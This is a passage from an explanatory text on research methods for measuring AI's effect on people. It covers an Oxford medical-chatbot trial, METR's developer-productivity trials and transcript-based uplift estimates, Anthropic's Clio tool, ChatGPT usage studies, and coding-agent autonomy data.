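The pilot had no group of people doing the same tasks without a chatbot, so it could not show whether the chatbots helped. A larger study at the University of Oxford, summarised in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), included such a group. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the make-up of the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong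 and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E.

The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no assigned chatbot. The last group could use whatever they normally would, including a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience, as Reuters reports in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). The study was therefore both a randomised trial and an example of staged use.

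The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without an assigned chatbot, and they did worse at naming the condition, which people who used search tools got right more than 40% of the time, according to Science News.

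Almost all of the failure to name the condition arose once people were involved, but the models chose the wrong action in 43.7% of cases even when they had the full scenario. Adding people raised that error rate by about 12 percentage points. Better communication alone would not have made these chatbots safe to rely on for deciding whether to call an ambulance.

### Where the exchange broke down

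The conversations show roughly where the correct diagnosis got lost. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases when people were using them. This gives three figures to compare:

full scenario given to the model: 94.9% correct

model's replies to a person: 65–73% included a correct condition

person's final answer: less than 34.5% correct

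The second figure is 22 to 30 percentage points lower than the first because the model was working from what a person had typed. People often left out symptoms or got them wrong. They tended to give information bit by bit, and many did not know which details a doctor would want.

The second loss was at least as large. If the model named a correct condition in at least 65% of cases, people passed it on in at most 53% of those cases (34.5 ÷ 65). Bean and colleagues found that the replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Some people ignored a correct diagnosis, much as clinicians in Nairobi ignored valid warnings.

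The models were also sensitive to wording. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was advised to seek help immediately, while the one who wrote "terrible headache" was told that it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could have been fatal for a real patient.

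These are only two memorable conversations, and the researchers closely read only about 30. That is enough to identify kinds of failure but not to show how common each is. The percentages above are better evidence of where the losses occurred.

The trial also tested chatbots that are now out of date. Its models were among the best in late 2024, but much stronger ones were available by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, argues that more medical knowledge would hardly have helped, because the models already got about 95% of the diagnoses right. This seems right for naming the condition, but newer models may also be better at asking questions, and the trial can't show whether they are. According to The Decoder, the researchers expect that a medical chatbot for the public would have to ask for information instead of relying on the user to know what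 matters.

Slow publication is a general problem for such trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run randomised studies of what AI adds to human performance, often called uplift studies. The remedies it documents include shared libraries of tasks and test set-ups with recorded versions, which should make it quicker to repeat a study when a new model comes out. In November 2026, NIST opened draft guidance for public comment, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. SI is the US government's current term for AI.

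### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted their result. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA than volunteers using the models scored on the study's tasks.

This shows that the exam scores were too high as forecasts of what users would achieve. They might still have ranked the models correctly, but a trial of only three models provides little evidence of this.

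The other inexpensive test used simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the patient. They also did better than the real participants and did not behave like them. This matters because Kulveit and colleagues, among others, recommend simulated users for quick tests during design, and many evaluations of AI agents already depend on them.

A larger comparison found the same bias outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style, and showed little realistic frustration or vagueness. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more favourable feedback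 than people did, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated both the agent's success rate and how much customers liked it.

One likely cause is that developers build most simulators from models trained to be helpful assistants. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and others, who instead trained models on the human side of real conversations. Assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users.

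*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists further faults, including simulated users who disclose information too early. The Oxford participants did the opposite, which was a large part of why they failed. A simulated patient who recites every symptom in the first message removes the difficulty the researcher needs to measure. The paper also warns that a simulator can sound natural and still approve broken work, so checking whether its messages read like a person's is not enough.

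As with the simulated pedestrians in Japan, researchers can correct for some of this only if they have real people to compare with.

### What a set task leaves out

The Oxford researchers found a large gap between the chatbots' scores and how well people did when using them, without observing any real patients. Staged use was better than observation for this purpose because every volunteer worked on cases with a known answer. Records of real patients asking a chatbot about headaches would not usually show which of them had bleeding on the brain.

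But the participants were acting out an illness from a script, and it is hard to say which way this biased the results. The script may have made the task easier by telling people which symptoms they had, whereas a real patient has to notice that her neck is stiff before she can mention it. On the other hand, a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the script doesn't cover, and she has much more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer, who loses nothing by picking the wrong option.

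The researchers also decided what people would ask about. In daily life, someone might ask a chatbot about a cold but phone for an ambulance when a headache is unbearable. Suppose that people with a chatbot choose the right action for 70% of mild problems and 30% of emergencies. A trial with equal numbers of each would find 50%. If nine out of ten real questions concern mild problems, the figure in use would be:

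(0.9 × 70%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 66%

The trial would then make outcomes for the average question look worse than they are, although the emergencies might still account for most of the harm. Brunswik would have objected that the researchers had sampled people carefully but not situations.

Records of ordinary use can supply some of what set tasks leave out. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed checks, about 600 a day, on Symptomate, a free public website for assessing symptoms, from January to August 2025. Users could choose a questionnaire or a chatbot, and nobody paid them or told them what to ask. The records include their symptoms, the time of day and the kind of care they intended to seek.

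These records are also incomplete, because they leave out people who gave up halfway. People who said they intended to see a doctor may not have gone, and the records can't show whether the advice was right. A later trial could draw its scenarios from these records, much as some benchmark designers use recorded requests, but its volunteers would still be asking about someone else's symptoms.

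## Software developers at work: a randomised trial and the records of their AI use

People can work on their own tasks in a randomised trial. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let software developers choose jobs from their own projects and randomised only whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025 AI made them slower, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so METR also tried using records of its own staff's AI use to estimate the time saved.

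### Their own tasks, assigned by coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

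Each developer listed real jobs to do. One was to fix a tool for splitting text into sentences, which treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers reported the time they spent on each job, including the time spent making any changes a reviewer asked for.

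Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split a job into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip and measuring how long each one took.

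The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they still thought it had saved them 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which jobs would take long, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But a researcher who relied only on their estimates of AI's effect would have got its direction wrong.

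### What the screen recordings added

The trial also included some observation, because the developers usually recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and used 84 hours of it after discarding recordings with problems. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting for it, and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

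The researchers considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to contribute. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn that these explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to split into many subgroups.

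Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, which is a form of reactivity. AI slowed them down about as much as it did the others, so the extra use probably doesn't explain the result.

Becker and colleagues caution that even in early 2025, AI could have helped people considerably if they were starting small projects or working on unfamiliar code. The tools they tested are now far out of date, so we can't use the 19% figure to judge how AI affects developers today.

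### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR reported the results in February 2026 but considers them an unreliable guide to the effect of AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

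| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone shows that AI saved time. The larger problem is that the trial missed some developers and tasks. According to METR (2026), more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

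METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the no-AI condition. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finished would be easier on average, making work without AI look faster than it is.

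The times developers reported for tasks had also become less reliable. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents, which can write and test code for a while without supervision. A developer who sets an agent to work, spends an hour on something else, and then takes five minutes to check the result could reasonably report either five minutes or 65 for that task.

### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

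A small example shows how much selection bias can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours and the other three to half an hour. For all ten tasks, the time with AI compared with the time without it is:

(7 × 1.8 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ (10 × 2) = 14.1 ÷ 20 = 0.705, or 29.5% less time

But the developer can't face doing the last three by hand, so he doesn't submit them. For the seven he submits, it is:

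(7 × 1.8) ÷ (7 × 2) = 12.6 ÷ 14 = 0.90, or 10% less time

The trial's estimate of 10% would be correct for the tasks it contained. The coin flip makes the AI and no-AI groups comparable, but it can't correct for tasks that were left out before assignment. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would narrow the interval around the same 10%.

Nobody knows how large this bias was in METR's second trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the trial's public data and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. When TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall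 estimate rose to about 20%.

TFD offers the 20% as a rough exercise, and it could be too high or too low. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, so the share of tasks withheld may be much smaller than half. But those tasks may also be unlike any in the data. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. That would be a 90% cut in time, far more than TFD's 12%.

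METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that the data are only very weak evidence of how much too low. It has considered randomly assigning each developer to have AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

METR has since run a trial in which everyone uses AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. But the trial compares one model with another, so it cannot show how much time either saves compared with working unaided,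 and everyone did a single task that METR had chosen.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents store a transcript of every session, so researchers can study people who would never agree to give up AI. Amy Deng tested this approach on seven of METR's technical staff and published the results in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, under the title *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. She used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which her colleagues had worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For each person and day, METR calculated:

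time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

Deng estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each period once even if he had typed in several sessions. This handles parallel agents better than self-reported times do, but it misses some of the work. Someone who types a message and then reads the agent's code for half an hour may have only ten minutes counted, which would make AI look more helpful than it was.

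Deng used two OpenAI models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent had done, while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Deng told it to ignore failed or abandoned work, and tasks that would not exist without AI, such as setting up the agent.

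If an engineer typed messages in 18 of these periods during a day, a total of three hours, and the grader estimated that the results would have taken 12 hours by hand, the time savings factor for that day would be 12 ÷ 3 = 4.

Across the seven people, the factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may have saved that person a lot of time, but with only seven people it is hard to separate the effect of this habit from other differences between them.

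### Checking the grader's estimates

Deng compared the grader with 34 human estimates. Four staff members had estimated the unaided time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one had estimated it for eight more from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. On average, the grader's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the human ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling of time counts the same for short and long tasks.

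As with laboratory and field effects in psychology, the grader's and the humans' estimates can correlate highly and still differ in size. If the grader's estimates were all double the humans', every time savings factor would be twice as large as with the human estimates. For the engineer above, the humans would have estimated 6 hours instead of the grader's 12, and the factor would be 2 instead of 4. The grader did give longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases, partly because it tended to count a job as successful when the user closed the session without complaining.

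The human estimates are also guesses, since nobody redid the jobs without AI. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts for no-AI tasks had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, so such guesses are informative but contain a lot of error. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* argues more generally that both people and AI systems are bad at estimating how long work takes.

Deng treats the factors as approximate. She thinks they can distinguish a tenfold speedup from no speedup or from a hundredfold one. They would be little use for distinguishing a factor of 1.5 from a factor of 2.

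### Why the result is a soft upper bound

METR calls the factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive people became. One reason is that the grader estimates how long a job would take an experienced engineer, but staff mostly do the jobs they know best. If the grader estimates six hours for a job that the person doing it could finish in three without AI, the factor comes out twice as high as it should.

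Task selection is another reason. People use a coding agent where they expect it to help, and its transcripts leave out the rest of their day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI saves nothing:

(4 hours × 4 + 4 hours × 1) ÷ 8 hours = 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5

The bound is "soft" partly because the rest of the day's work could also raise the figure. If the researcher used a chatbot for two hours of writing and gained more from it there than in coding, the overall factor could exceed the one for coding. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the staff she studied.

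The third reason, task substitution, is the hardest to correct for. When AI makes jobs easier, people do some they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a convenient but unnecessary tool. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". One staff member assessed eight code changes and would not have made 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If such work were worth nothing, and made up the same share of the engineer's 12 hours in the earlier example, only 6.4 hours would count and the factor would fall from 4 to 2.1. Most of it is presumably worth something, so the true factor would lie between 2.1 and 4.

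METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, works out a case in which nothing is wrong with the time estimates. Before AI, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are two ways to calculate how much AI helped:

old tasks: 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with AI = 1.33

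new tasks: 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with AI = 1.50

The value of her work increases by between 33% and 50%. The 33% figure leaves out what she gained by using the spare two hours for more pull requests. The 50% figure assumes that without AI she would still have wanted eight pull requests, even if each took an hour. The gap between the two figures grows quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, and she again splits her day equally between the two kinds of work, the figures become 67% and 200%.

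Transcripts measure the new tasks, while a trial comes closer to measuring the old ones, although METR's developers also had AI when they chose their tasks. The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, but the developers in the first trial apparently did not.

### Engineers' output at OpenAI and Anthropic

The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to finished code, which is public for many projects. It studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer without AI, and took the median estimate. It then added up the hours for each person on each day.

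| Quarter | Days on which someone contributed | Share worth 24 hours or more of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (part) | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (part) | 844 | 8.2% |

No engineer could do 24 hours of work in a day without AI, so a growing share of such days suggests a growing effect of AI. The share rose from 1% at the end of 2025 to 8%. Epoch AI describes a rise from 2% to 8%, but this is less well supported because the 2% comes from two days out of 101.

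The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. They agreed much less about the hours, and for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates were 2.5 times too long, a "24-hour" day would contain 9.6 hours of work, a long but possible day. Error in the estimates could by itself create an upward trend only if it grew, for example if AI-written code became longer and the graders counted the extra length as extra work.

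Epoch AI had no measured times to check the estimates against. It also saw only finished code, so Deng's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to its version of the method. It treats its results as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

Simple counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps 2.5 times as productive. If coding used to take half their time and AI sped up nothing else, then in a standard economic model eight times the code means √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The figure would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, code written with AI allowed was between 1.22 and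 2.57 times as long as code written without it, too wide a range to show how much lower the figure should be.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The pace of improvement is a different measure from time saved on a task, because it also depends on computing power and on which research the company pursues. Outsiders can check little of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

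### Asking people about value instead of speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about how much AI had helped them. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents therefore seem to recognise that some of what they now do faster was not worth much.

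There are good reasons to discount even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

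Looking back, the respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial in which AI slowed developers down was under way. They may have been right, since they were different people from the developers in the trial and did different work, but those developers were just as sure that AI was helping them.

### Records with a comparison group

Company records allow a quasi-experiment when some firms start using AI before others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. Suppose adopters go from 100 pull requests a week to 140, while the others go from 100 to 110 over the same months. The researcher attributes only 30 of the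 adopters' 40 extra pull requests to AI, because the adopters would presumably have gained the other 10 anyway.

After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished jobs did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the code needed revision. An analysis of the same engineers' transcripts might have found that they saved a lot of time writing code, but missed the extra code their colleagues had to review.

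This design assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on things like security checks and legal approval. If firms that were about to grow also bought AI sooner, the estimates would be too high. The design does avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody had to agree to work without AI.

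### Calibrating trials and transcripts against each other

The results are easier to compare as speed factors, where 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast. A task that takes 18% less time has a factor of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22.

| Evidence | People | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
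| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 (median answer) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | about 1.5 to 13 (range between people) |

The second trial probably underestimates the gains from AI, because it lost tasks and people with large gains. The transcripts contain mainly tasks on which people expected AI to help, including some they would never have done by hand, so they probably overestimate the gains. The midpoint of the two estimates should not be taken as the true gain, because the transcripts come from different people doing different work with somewhat newer tools, and part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how much AI helped.

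To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply both to the same tasks, so that a difference in results could not come from which tasks people had chosen. METR suggests checking the transcript method against a randomised trial. Developers in a trial could save their transcripts whenever they were allowed AI, and researchers could compare the grader's time savings factor for those tasks with the speedup that the trial measured.

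An easier check could use data that METR already has. Its trials recorded how long developers took on tasks without AI, including 110 tasks in the first trial. A grader like Epoch AI's could estimate those times from the finished code. If its estimates averaged 1.6 times the recorded hours, a time savings factor of 4 would shrink to 2.5. But the developers were asked to submit jobs of two hours or less, so the check would provide little evidence about the 20-hour jobs that people now refuse to do without AI.

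To estimate the time saved on those tasks, someone would have to do a few of them without AI. Developers might accept a one-in-ten chance of losing AI on a task more readily than a one-in-two chance, especially at higher pay. Having so few unaided tasks would make the estimate less precise, but the unequal odds would not bias it if the analysis accounted for them. Researchers could also ask developers to list the tasks they still withheld and estimate how long each would take, to learn how much work the trial was missing. If developers also marked which tasks they would have done anyway, researchers could calculate the time saved separately for those and for the Cadillac tasks.

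## Usage records of chatbots and coding agents

When METR estimated how much time its staff saved with AI, it could ask them how long the work would have taken without it. A company that studies its chatbot's users has millions of conversations with strangers, which may include private details such as medical symptoms or complaints about a boss. Its staff could never read them all, and most users would not want them to. AI companies have therefore built tools in which a model reads the conversations and researchers see only summaries and totals. These tools allow naturalistic observation on a much larger scale than psychologists can achieve with sound recorders.

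### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic uses. It works in five steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts features, such as the language, the number of messages and a short summary of what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together.
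3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model checks the remaining descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information.
5. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, so that staff can start with "cooking" and work down.

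A question about what to make with half a cabbage might go in a group called "suggest recipes for leftover ingredients". Private information includes anything that would identify a person or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. By comparison, coding the sound recordings for the study of talkativeness took tens of thousands of hours. In a sample of a million conversations from Anthropic's consumer plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%.

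### What Clio loses, and how Anthropic checked it

Each step loses some information. The model that summarises the conversations can miss sarcasm or misread slang, and it sometimes leaves out requests from long conversations that cover several topics. The grouping software assigns every conversation to one group, even if the conversation fits none of them well. The title of a varied group may be too broad, or describe only the most common conversations in it.

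The minimum group size removes rare uses. Suppose one conversation in 20,000 is about feeding a child with an unusual metabolic disorder. A sample of 100,000 would contain about five of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives 50 as an example of a minimum. With that minimum, a researcher would need about a million conversations before this group could appear. The software might instead put the five with ordinary questions about children's meals, where they would be counted but not identified. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

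Anthropic checked the steps separately and together. Staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of these conversations were a random sample, and for those the figure was 93%, with a margin of error from about 86% to 97%. In a separate check of the groups, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of ordinary conversations with both a correct summary and a correct group is:

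0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90

To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% for a similar set on harmful topics. These tests were probably easier than real use, because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a topic and a related model then identified it, whereas real users switch between unrelated topics in the same conversation.

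Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse of its products, with weaker privacy protection. For this use, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, Clio detected a large group of accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

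### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, is the largest published study of a chatbot's users. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample was 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The researchers excluded business accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, and people who had deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. A model classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

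The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. People did not use ChatGPT less for work. Work messages grew 3.4-fold, but other messages grew eightfold. Out of every 100 messages at the start:

work: 47 × 3.4 = 160

other: 53 × 8 = 424

other as a share of the total: 424 ÷ 584 = 73%

Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of ChatGPT messages, seeking information 21%, and computer programming only 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, although a ranking based on posts in online forums had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. People are probably more likely to post about using a chatbot for comfort than about using one to reword an email.

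The sample is so large that chance hardly affects these percentages. Mistakes by the classifier matter much more. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, objects that the researchers checked their classifiers on only 149 public conversations, and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another. Suppose the model recognises 85% of work messages but also labels 10% of personal messages as work. If the true work share fell from 50% to 30%, the model would report:

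before: (0.85 × 50%) + (0.10 × 50%) = 47.5%

after: (0.85 × 30%) + (0.10 × 70%) = 32.5%

It would get the direction right but report a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 20. Classifying ten million messages would not correct this.

### The 2026 figures

OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name OpenAI Signals. The October 2026 release covers a million messages a month and uses the same classification instructions as the 2025 study. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 spreadsheets.

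| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

These figures are not fully comparable with the 2025 series. According to OpenAI, the earlier study picked random conversations and then one message from each, whereas Signals picks messages directly, so long conversations count for more. If one work conversation has 20 messages and nine personal ones have two each, work makes up 10% of the conversations but 53% of the messages (20 ÷ 38). A researcher who joined the two series could therefore mistake the change in sampling for a change in behaviour.

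Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the table also doesn't show that people have stopped using OpenAI's products to write code. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Business accounts also take work out of the sample. If consumers send 50 work messages and 50 personal ones, and 20 of the work messages then move to business accounts, the work share in the sample drops from 50% to 37.5% (30 ÷ 80), even though people are using ChatGPT as they did before. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

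### How much freedom people give a coding agent

Chat records show what people ask for, and the records of a coding agent also show how closely people supervise it. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

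Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

This is plausible, but interruptions per turn are an awkward measure of how closely users watch Claude. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as beginners' turns, their interruption rate of 9% per turn is slightly lower per minute than the beginners' 5%. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

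The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out.

The figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users could have caused this drop even if existing users behaved as before. Suppose existing users take a million turns, 1,000 of which last over 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all of them short, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile drops.

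Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. It supports this partly by comparing the length of agent runs with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But the agent may need much less time than the person. If it could do the same work in half an hour, a 45-minute run would be longer than the task requires. Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable.

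The study also looked at 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Many of the riskiest, such as stealing passwords, seemed to come from security tests, and Anthropic could not tell which actions had real consequences. Records of ordinary use can therefore contain a good deal of testing.

### Trust, defaults or departures

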